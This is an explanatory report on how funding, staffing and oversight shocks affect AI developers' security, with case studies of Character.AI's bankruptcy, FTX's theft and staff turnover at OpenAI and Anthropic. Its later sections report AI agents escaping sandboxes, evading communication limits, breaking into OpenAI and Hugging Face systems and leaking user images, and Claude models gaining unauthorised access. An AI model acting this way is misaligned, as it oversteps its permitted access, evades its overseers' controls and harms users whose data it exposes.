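# Security and operational discipline of AI developers under funding or staffing shocks

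## What AI developers protect, and what counts as a shock

At a company that builds AI models, security discipline means carrying out the routines that protect its assets from theft and misuse, every time and as written. Operational discipline means running, maintaining and changing systems safely with the same reliability. Most of the work is dull. Staff check who can open which files, install updates, read logs and answer alarms at night. This takes money and staff time every week and earns nothing directly, so it is easy to cut when funding falls, people leave or outsiders stop checking.

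### The assets

A developer's most valuable possession is usually its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) put the research and development behind a set of weights in the billions of dollars. The paper discloses that some of them sell security services to AI developers. The size of the file helps the defender, because copying terabytes of data in bulk is slow and fairly easy to notice.

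Training methods lack that property. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a training secret can be a couple of lines of code. An engineer can memorise it and leave with it, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs.

Developers also have to protect models that the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds, including versions without safety guardrails, which staff use for testing, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Some of these are more dangerous than any model the companies sell. The essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of them, because a small derivative that one team uses internally may never go through a risk evaluation.

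Running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with access to tools and networks, need a different kind of protection. A thief may want to hijack an agent, but the developer also has to limit what the agent itself can reach. Operational discipline can fail without a thief, as it did in three incidents reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them onto the internet.

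Finally, developers protect users' conversations, which can include medical worries, business plans and source code. A leak would mainly harm people outside the company, who have no say in how well it keeps up its routines.

### Why a theft of weights is permanent

Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not learn of a theft for a long time. Recovering a stolen copy does not guarantee that the thief has no others.

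A stolen access key is a much milder problem than stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors obtained a key that gave them access to several models, one of them for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document. The contractors never had the weights, so they could no longer use the models once the key stopped working.

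Someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and RAND notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The developer can't monitor how a stolen model is used or stop the thief by banning accounts, and the thief can remove the safety training, as Thiergart said. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but it can still be used to do the same harm as on the day it was stolen.

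### An ordinary week

Each specific safeguard is called a control and should have a control owner, a named person responsible for keeping it working.

In an access review, a manager goes through the list of people who can reach the model weights and removes those who no longer need to. Without these reviews the list keeps growing, because staff ask for access but seldom ask to lose it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted the list cut to the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. When engineers leave, the security team closes their accounts, collects their laptops and changes the keys they knew. These keys are secret strings that programs use to gain access, and a copied key keeps working after its holder's account has closed.

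Patching means installing the fixes that software makers issue for known flaws. Skipping a patch rarely causes harm immediately. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years. The SamSam ransomware, active from 2015 to 2018, exploited flaws identified between 2010 and 2012.

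Reading logs and answering alarms is continuous work. Most alarms are false, and staff need discipline to check the hundredth as carefully as the first. Under RAND's benchmark, even a modest level of security requires qualified staff to be available constantly. A week has 168 hours, so filling one such post takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness or holidays.

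On Friday the team rehearses an incident in which a key has leaked. It times how long it takes to find out what the key gave access to and to disable it. Rehearsals turn up mundane problems, such as an emergency contact who left in the spring.

Every part of this week depends on money and staff. Slack is staff time, money or equipment beyond what a normal day needs, and it lets the team rehearse on Friday even when Tuesday's patching has overrun. Without slack, known but unfinished fixes build up into a maintenance backlog. If an alarm breaks, the team may assign a person to keep watch until someone repairs it, a compensatory measure that uses more staff time. If the engineer who looked after the alarm resigns and nobody takes over, the alarm becomes an orphaned control and may keep sending warnings to a mailbox that no one opens.

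Some controls should survive such losses better than others. Software can enforce some of the ten controls Anthropic lists for its model weights, such as a cap on outgoing data or hourly re-authentication, with little daily labour, but two-party approval needs a second qualified person every time. RAND recommends enforcing policy through code where possible, although somebody still has to maintain the code and refuse requests for exceptions. Strong controls in one area also can't make up for a gap in another. RAND describes 38 ways of gaining access to weights, and a company that patches its software perfectly can still lose them through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy.

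### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts defences into five cumulative levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each level should stop. It interviewed 32 experts to help draw up a benchmark list of measures for each level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the work it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers firing at random | Software updates, access logs, basic incident response |
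| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Logs of all sensitive interactions, outside reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Manual monitoring, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Integrity tests of employees, attempts to steal the company's own weights, four layers |
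| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 list would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024.

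In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort to make SL5 possible, guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. This was a personal estimate, because no company had publicly stated its level. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 and credited Anthropic with one or two measures from the SL4 list.

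Anthropic's own statements are consistent with this. In May 2025 it described its weight protections as aimed at non-state attackers. Its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. By August 2026 the company excluded sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods from its scope, and said that no frontier developer could stop such states. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood in October 2026, sets a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening internal systems, and Anthropic says there that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), from the SL5 Task Force that Thiergart co-leads, gives 2028 or 2029 as the time by which state-proof security should be achievable.

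If these estimates are about right, the leading companies have little margin. RAND's SL2 benchmark does not cover insiders. A developer at SL3 that let its monitoring and insider-threat programme lapse during layoffs would lose its protection against insiders just when more people were leaving with a grievance.

### Three kinds of shock

A shock is a sudden fall in an organisation's money, staff or outside oversight.

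A funding shock can be a failed funding round, a collapse in revenue or, at the extreme, a bankruptcy. Developers are likely to cut back planned improvements first, because these have no users yet who would object. Gekker and colleagues list cost and organisational capacity among the reasons companies delay security fixes that already exist.

Staffing shocks include layoffs, resignations and poaching by rivals, and they can happen even at well-funded companies. Headcount is a poor measure of the damage. Losing the only person who understands the key-management system may weaken security controls more than losing fifty salespeople.

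An oversight shock occurs when a regulator loses its budget, a board loses its independent members or an outside evaluator loses access. Even if the company's own practices stay the same, it loses an independent check that could catch a lapse. AI developers are unusually exposed because they can choose to withdraw from much of their oversight. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary.

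Developers that never built security and operational discipline can have similar lapses, which are easy to mistake for the effects of a shock. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers racing one another may treat security as a costly constraint, and it cites former employees who described a lax approach at well-funded companies. A lack of access reviews after layoffs can be attributed to the layoffs only if someone was doing those reviews beforehand.

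The other is growth that outruns the safeguards, when money and staff are both rising but a developer adds data centres, suppliers and employees faster than it can secure them. Anthropic added goals for physical and platform security in October 2026 because its data centre construction was ramping up. Five months earlier, it had pushed back a deadline for research on highly secure environments from May to September to free resources for more urgent hardening. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February, so a shortage of security labour does not prove there has been a shock.

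Telling the three apart requires records that begin before the fall and show that the routine ran and then stopped. Such records are rare for AI companies. The remedies also differ. A cash reserve or a protected minimum of staff does little for a company that had no routine to protect.

### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

Decline can also come gradually, with no single event behind it. The standard account is *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. It describes working practice as bounded by three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers try to stay away from the first and staff from the second, and both pressures move practice towards the third, a movement called drift. Layers of protection, which RAND's higher levels depend on, make drift harder to see because one person's shortcut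 has no visible effect while the other layers hold. In Rasmussen's terms, a money or staff shock increases the pressure towards the safety limit, and an oversight shock removes some of what resists it.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains why the people involved often see nothing wrong. It examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. For years engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and went on flying, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan found that people were largely following their organisation's procedures, under pressure of schedule and budget. They had come to treat a departure from the rules as normal because nothing bad had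 followed, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Security is more prone to this than spaceflight in one respect, because a company whose weights have been copied may not know it, whereas shuttle engineers could inspect the seals after a flight.

Both processes can occur in prosperous years. A shock may speed them up or set off the capability trap, a cycle in which neglected upkeep creates urgent work that crowds out further upkeep.

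### Why the question is live, and where the evidence comes from

Funding for AI began to look less certain in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). Neither figure is a shock in the sense used here, and neither shows that anyone has cut a security routine. But a company with losses that large depends on continued investment, and a long fall in share prices could make investors stop funding it.

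The AI industry's record is too short to show what would follow a funding or staffing shock. Mitch and colleagues note that there is little precedent for private AI companies' security lapses causing serious harm to society, and they looked for lessons in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, among others. Older institutions are also easier to study because officials investigated their failures. Investigators of a refinery explosion or a break-in at a nuclear weapons site could examine maintenance records, budgets and staffing, and question the people involved. AI companies mostly choose what to disclose. The comparison is rougher for theft, because a guard can discover that uranium is missing by counting the containers, but no such count will reveal that a file was copied.

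## Insolvency at Character.AI and FTX

Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, lost its founders to Google in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Few well-known AI companies have failed so publicly, though Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* (2026) mentions Builder.ai's insolvency in 2025. The court papers contain more information about Character.AI's costs and staff than most healthy AI companies disclose. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had never protected its assets properly, and thieves took hundreds of millions of dollars from it on the day it filed for bankruptcy.

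### Character.AI's decline

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology and hired both founders back. About 30 researchers went with them, according to press reports. Later that month Character.AI laid off at least 5% of its staff, mostly from marketing and recruiting, according to NDTV's *AI Chatbot Startup Character.AI Lays Off At Least 5% Of Its Staff*. The layoffs probably had little direct effect on security.

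Losing the researchers changed the company much more. It stopped developing its own models and relied on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. By August 2025 its roughly 70 employees owned the company, and it was looking for a buyer or new investors. It expected to reach $50 million in annualised revenue by the end of that year. Bankruptcy documents cited in BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* show that it took in $2.8 million in December, which is about $34 million annualised.

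The main cost was computing. The table combines BetaKit's revenue figure with numbers that the news site 404 Media found in the court papers, as summarised in Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026). The 2026 averages are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Period | Computing, per month | Pay and benefits, per month | Revenue |
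| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $13.8 million | not reported | not reported |
| 2025 | $10 million | not reported | $2.8 million in December |
| January to August 2026 | about $7 million | about $2.5 million | $5.3 million in August, the best month |

The company had roughly halved its computing bill by simplifying its models and moving some work to cheaper infrastructure. It also cut staff, put advertisements in the app and began charging for extra features. But in August 2026 it still spent more on computing than it earned, about 58 cents per active user compared with about 44 cents in revenue, according to an estimate Finance.ua cites.

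Character.AI was then losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing and pay account for about half of that, leaving some $4 million to $5 million a month for everything else. Legal costs were probably a large part of the remainder, since families had sued the company over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers who used its chatbots, and Kentucky and Pennsylvania had also brought cases. The published figures do not list security spending separately, so they don't show whether the cuts affected it.

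Character.AI approached 28 possible partners for money. According to Finance.ua, only one made an offer, and it proved unworkable. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left to become Disney's chief technology officer from 2 October 2026. On 12 October the company filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure in which a company keeps operating under court supervision while it restructures or sells its assets. It estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

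Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology. It also offered jobs to 66 employees at a combined $60 million a year and set aside another $30 million to retain them, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026). Character.AI had been spending about $30 million a year on pay and benefits for its entire staff, so it could not have matched Disney's offer for half of the 66. The "vast majority" of those offered jobs accepted within days, according to the filing described in NDTV Profit's *Disney to Hire Character.AI's Staff in $60 Million Deal*.

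Disney insisted on doing its deal with Character.AI through a bankruptcy court, citing the startup's shrinking cash and growing legal risk, according to filings reported by Mathur in *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. The deal gave Disney the engineers and a technology licence, and left the lawsuits, the app and the users' chats with the bankrupt company.

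### Who is responsible for security in Chapter 11

After a Chapter 11 filing, the existing managers normally stay in charge and remain responsible for patches, access reviews and alarms. Federal law requires them to keep obeying state law, including its data protection rules, while they run the business. A judge must approve the sale of the company and other steps outside its ordinary business. Creditors can object, as can the US Trustee, a Justice Department office that supervises bankruptcies. None of them would normally check whether the company had closed a departed engineer's account.

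Character.AI's managers kept this responsibility while most of the people who did the work were moving to Disney. Disney agreed that some of them would help Character.AI "safely operate" its platform for a limited period under a "transition services" arrangement, according to a company statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026).

This is much better than losing staff overnight, because the people who know the systems keep running them. But it disrupts the usual routine for leavers, since some engineers have to keep their access to models and chats after joining a different company, and someone has to remember to remove it when the arrangement ends. Any control that one of these engineers looks after will then be orphaned unless the buyer has hired a replacement.

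It is unclear how many people stayed behind or what they did. Disney's 66 offers covered more than half the workforce, so Character.AI had fewer than 132 employees at the time, and between a handful and about 65 of them received no offer. If the 66 included everyone who managed encryption keys or answered alarms, even 60 remaining staff in other jobs would be little help with security.

News reports and law-firm notes on the case do not give the number of security staff or identify who had custody of the models during the sale, and they report no breach. The filings listed in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) are about bidding, the choice of buyer and privacy. There is no public evidence that security failed, but the lack of reported breaches is only weak evidence that it held up, especially when a shrinking team has less time to read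 logs.

Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, a group of insolvency lawyers, argue that checks on bankrupt AI companies need to cover model design, data origin, infrastructure ownership, privacy and security, as well as finances and contracts. Such checks could at least have established who maintained which control before the staff left. If any bidder for Character.AI carried them out, the results are not public.

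### What was for sale

The company put nearly everything it had up for sale, apart from the Disney licence. According to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026), the proposed contract covered the website, the apps, the platform's software, and the AI models and their parameters. It also covered training datasets, raw data, user profiles, user-created characters and chat content. The buyer would receive accounts used to operate the platform. It would need to change every password and key for those accounts that former staff might know.

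The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a profile and to data such as IP addresses, which can reveal a user's rough location. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the package also included risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. Users had discussed suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and self-harm, sometimes with characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

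The models were probably less attractive to a thief. Character.AI had been fine-tuning open-weight models, which anyone can download in their original form. Someone who stole its newer models would gain the results of that fine-tuning and possibly fragments of users' conversations, because models can memorise parts of their training data. The case is therefore more useful for understanding how insolvency affects users' data than for understanding the theft of frontier weights that only their developer has.

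A company can sell a model and still keep a copy. Google obtained a licence to Character.AI's technology in 2024, Disney is due to get one, and a third company is buying the business. The reports do not specify whether Disney's licence includes weights. If it does, another set of systems will hold files that need protecting. After a sale, someone has to delete the copies left on the seller's servers, backups and test machines, but a company with few remaining staff may not have anyone who knows where they all are.

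### The dispute over users' chats

The US Trustee's objection was based on Character.AI's privacy policy, which allowed the company to disclose users' data in connection with a sale of the company. But a separate notice on its website said it did not sell personal information for money, and users had a right to opt out of any sale. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the Trustee found this ambiguous and argued that users had not been warned that their intimate conversations would be sold. In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that anything said would stay "just between you and me".

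Other companies have been clearer. The genetic-testing company 23andMe, for example, had warned customers in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that a buyer of its assets might receive their personal information and would have to follow the statement's requirements. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri examined the statement in the company's 2025 bankruptcy.

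In late October the US Trustee said the judge must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who examines a proposed sale of personal data and advises the court. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the appointment on 17 November. A group of state attorneys general had asked for an ombudsman with broad responsibilities, but the judge chose the company's narrower version (Sullivan, 2026, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*).

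The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman the next day, 19 days before the hearing on the sale. The ombudsman's report is supposed to describe how the sale could help or harm consumers' privacy and how the court could limit the harm, which could include setting security conditions for the buyer. But the report only advises on the sale, and nothing in the published descriptions of the job requires the ombudsman to monitor the company's systems in the meantime. The ombudsman is paid from the bankrupt company's remaining money.

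The states' opposition had begun two days after the bankruptcy filing, when 40 attorneys general formally told the court about unresolved safety and privacy problems. Alaska's acting attorney general also noted that Character.AI had restricted minors' access to some features voluntarily, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A new owner could reverse those restrictions.

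On 20 November a coalition of states objected to the proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The company was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the contract named no parent company or investors. The attorneys general argued that the contract did not oblige the buyer to respect the existing privacy policy or users' deletion requests after the sale, and that the buyer could resell the data without telling users or the court.

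They also noticed that the only Character.AI employee the buyer had to hire was the company's top lawyer. This may matter more for security than the buyer's age. A new company has no security team of its own, and this one wasn't contractually required to hire anyone who had run Character.AI's controls. It might hire them anyway, or find better people, but most of the people who had worked with the systems had already accepted jobs at Disney.

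The states asked the judge to reject the sale, or at least to exclude the most sensitive data and any models trained on it. Jones supports excluding the models. Deleting a child's conversations does not remove what a model has learned from them, and people can sometimes recover personal details from a trained model. There are precedents for destroying such models. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission obtained an order requiring WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy children's data and any models or algorithms built from it. It had earlier imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum.

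Whether such an order would be practical for Character.AI depends on its records. According to the states' filings, the company told the proposed buyer that it had recorded where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The court could use good records to separate the affected models from the rest, but if the records are poor, it may have to allow or block the sale of all the models. If the record-keeping lapsed as staff left, nobody may have noticed, because nobody had to rely on the records until the sale.

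Character.AI replied that Smirks and Pangs was buying the platform to continue operating it, and that this was not a sale of data to a data buyer. It said users' information had to move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The company also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18.

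That meets part of the states' objection. Crowell & Moring notes that courts may more readily accept a buyer in the same line of business than an unrelated data buyer. But the published statements do not explain how the company will identify minors who gave a false age, and removing minors' accounts does not settle the question of the models. The contract excludes data that Character.AI was legally required to delete before the sale closes, so users who made valid deletion requests in time should have some protection. Those who ask later will depend on the buyer and on the laws where they live.

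### The auction and the next handover

Smirks and Pangs opened the bidding with an offer of $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities it would take over. At a hearing on 24 November, Judge Shannon accepted it as the opening bidder after the company disclosed that a venture fund, Octave Fund I, was financing the offer. The US Trustee and the ombudsman, who had objected to the secrecy, withdrew that objection but kept the right to challenge other parts of the sale.

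Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. It will pay $24.7 million in cash, and non-cash items bring its bid to about $32 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won its licence for the $20 million it had originally offered. The judge had not approved either sale by 5 December. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around 31 December, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

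Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how Character.AI built them. The case for caution is good, but at the rate of losses reported before the filing, each extra week would cost about $2 million. From the filing to the end of December, losses at that rate would total $21 million to $24 million, nearly all the cash that the app will bring in. Costs may have fallen since Disney took on much of the staff, but the company still has a strong reason to finish quickly. A quick sale leaves less time to list accounts, change keys and teach new people how the systems work.

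If the judge approves the sale, a company formed in November will take over the service. The original engineers have already left for Google or Disney, and former staff now at Disney have been helping to run it. People can lose track of a security control in each of these handovers without anyone deciding to drop it. The buyer would also have to fund security for a business that was recently losing more each month than it earned. A plan for closing or transferring the company, drawn up while it still had money and staff, could have made a specific person responsible for each control.

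### FTX and the first night of bankruptcy

FTX ran out of money in early November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw more than it could pay. Early on 11 November its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, signed over control to John J. Ray III, an insolvency specialist who had overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron. FTX and more than a hundred affiliated companies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy that day. By the evening, unauthorized transfers were moving large amounts of cryptocurrency out of its wallets.

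Estimates of the loss vary with the prices used and the wallets counted. FTX's new management put it at about $415 million in January 2023, while the blockchain analysis company Elliptic estimated $477 million.

Anyone who has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a secret number, can spend its coins. Careful exchanges keep most of their keys on devices that never connect to the internet and require several people to approve a large transfer. In its first interim report on control failures, published in April 2023, Ray's team found that FTX did neither. FTX kept nearly all its coins in wallets connected to the internet and stored private keys in its rented cloud systems. It left the keys to more than $100 million in assets unencrypted on a server.

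FTX had no dedicated security staff and no chief security officer. Two senior software developers, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, handled security alongside their main work, although neither had training in it. The new managers found some keys labeled "use this" or "do not use", with no explanation. FTX also had no complete inventory of its wallets and no reliable system for alerting anyone when coins left them.

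FTX had not built these protections before its bankruptcy, although it had raised close to $2 billion from investors and could easily have hired a security team. The theft therefore does not prove that losing money weakens controls.

The bankruptcy created an unusually good opportunity for theft. The filing had made FTX's trouble public, many employees were leaving, and Ray's team had been in charge for less than a day. According to a federal indictment unsealed in January 2024, a gang member used a false identity document at a mobile phone shop to take over the phone number of an employee at an unnamed company, which Bloomberg identified as FTX. Prosecutors allege that the gang received the codes sent to that number, entered the company's systems and took more than $400 million on 11 and 12 November 2022. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether the gang chose the date because of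 the filing, though the timing would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

Staff and advisers noticed the withdrawals on the public blockchain and spent the night moving what was left. According to *Wired*'s October 2023 account, FTX had just engaged a specialist custodian, BitGo, but BitGo needed time to prepare secure wallets, and coins were still leaving. The team improvised by sending between $400 million and $500 million to a hardware wallet, a device about the size of a USB stick, that an adviser to the new management had. They later transferred the money to BitGo. The overnight effort secured more than $1 billion in total.

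Neither the custodian nor the new managers knew FTX's systems, so the rescue depended on staff who had been there before them and could find and use the keys, but who were also potential suspects. On 12 November the securities regulator in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, ordered another transfer of coins to a wallet it controlled. Thieves, managers and the regulator had all moved large sums out of FTX within about a day, and outsiders watching the blockchain had trouble telling theft from rescue. A few days later, Ray's lawyers told the US court that the Bahamian government had directed unauthorised access to FTX's systems.

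Character.AI's handover has been much slower than FTX's. Weeks separate the filing from the planned transfer, and former engineers are still helping to run the service, so the company has a better chance of knowing who should have access to what. But it has the same basic difficulty as FTX, because a request from someone with no legitimate reason for access is harder to spot when managers, advisers, bidders and borrowed staff all have one.

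### Stolen coins and copied weights

Two issuers of digital tokens froze roughly a tenth of what thieves took from FTX. Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze about $31 million of its coins, and Paxos froze about $20 million in gold-backed tokens. Most of the rest ended up in currencies that no issuer can freeze, but investigators could still follow it. About 180,000 units of one of these currencies, ether, sat untouched until the end of September 2023, when blockchain analysts saw them start to move.

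A public ledger records who controls each coin, and only one wallet can hold a coin at a time. FTX's loss was therefore visible within hours, and its staff could save the remaining coins by moving them to new wallets, where a thief with the old keys could not take them.

None of these remedies works for copied weights. No ledger records the copies, and no issuer can freeze them. Moving the original to a safer server protects it from later theft but does not affect copies already taken, and the same is true of users' chats. An AI developer does have more time than FTX had to stop a theft. A key is short enough to write on a piece of paper, and whoever has it can transfer millions of dollars in minutes, while copying a large model's weights is slow enough for staff to interrupt. But someone has to respond to the alarm, and in the first days of a bankruptcy that person may be resigning or waiting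 to hear who the new employer is.

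## Staff turnover and lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Character.AI lost its engineers as its money ran out, whereas OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have lost prominent safety staff while their revenue was rising steeply. Both companies reported serious lapses in 2026, and some who left have blamed a careless culture. It is harder to establish whether the departures weakened security, partly because most of those who left studied or assessed AI models rather than patching servers or answering alarms.

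### OpenAI's staff and security, 2024 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI ended the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

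The team did research, so its disbanding is not direct evidence about security. A complaint from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member whom OpenAI had dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak, is more relevant. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling the protection of model weights and key algorithms "egregiously insufficient". If he was right, the weakness predated the departures. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

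Until May 2024 OpenAI also required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the requirement. Because of these agreements, silence from people who left before then is poor evidence that security was good.

In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which tries to stop employees from passing model weights and other secrets to outsiders. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company confirmed the dismissals to The Information and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. This is the OpenAI staff change most relevant to the theft of weights, since RAND's SL3 benchmark includes an insider-threat programme. But OpenAI may have replaced them with people who have different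 skills. The reports don't give the number of people who left or joined.

By July 2025 OpenAI was tightening its security, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). It restricted information about each project to the people working on it and introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive labs. It also blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet by default and kept some off outside networks entirely. It had hired a new security chief, Dane Stuckey, and put Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, on its board. The changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January that was allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output.

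OpenAI added controls in the same year that it dismissed insider-risk staff. The reporting relied on unnamed sources and described new rules, which is weaker evidence than records of staff following them. The rules also slowed work. One person complained that employees "either had everything or nothing", though access later became more fine-grained. Someone has to decide what each employee can access, and a company that adds staff and projects quickly will have more requests to review.

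### The disputed break-up of the Preparedness team

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under one vice president, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The merger could bring safety staff into research decisions earlier. It also makes one executive responsible for both the speed of research and the checks that slow it down.

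A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI called the change "streamlining" ahead of a planned share listing. A spokesperson then denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

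Both accounts describe senior staff in charge of separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team. For operational discipline, it matters more whether someone is responsible for each control. Clear responsibility for biological risk or hacking may be an improvement, but the public descriptions do not identify who was responsible for the test environments in which all these groups run their models.

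ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the ethics chief, the chief futurist and several business executives were also leaving, and that some employees took the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

### Which routines failed in 2026

During training and testing in May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and stop them communicating with one another. In July they broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more cases of unauthorised activity, some of which leaked private images from ChatGPT users, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

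People or software detected problems several times before OpenAI understood what was happening. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its September entry comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
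| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared service | The security team repaired the service and evaluations resumed |
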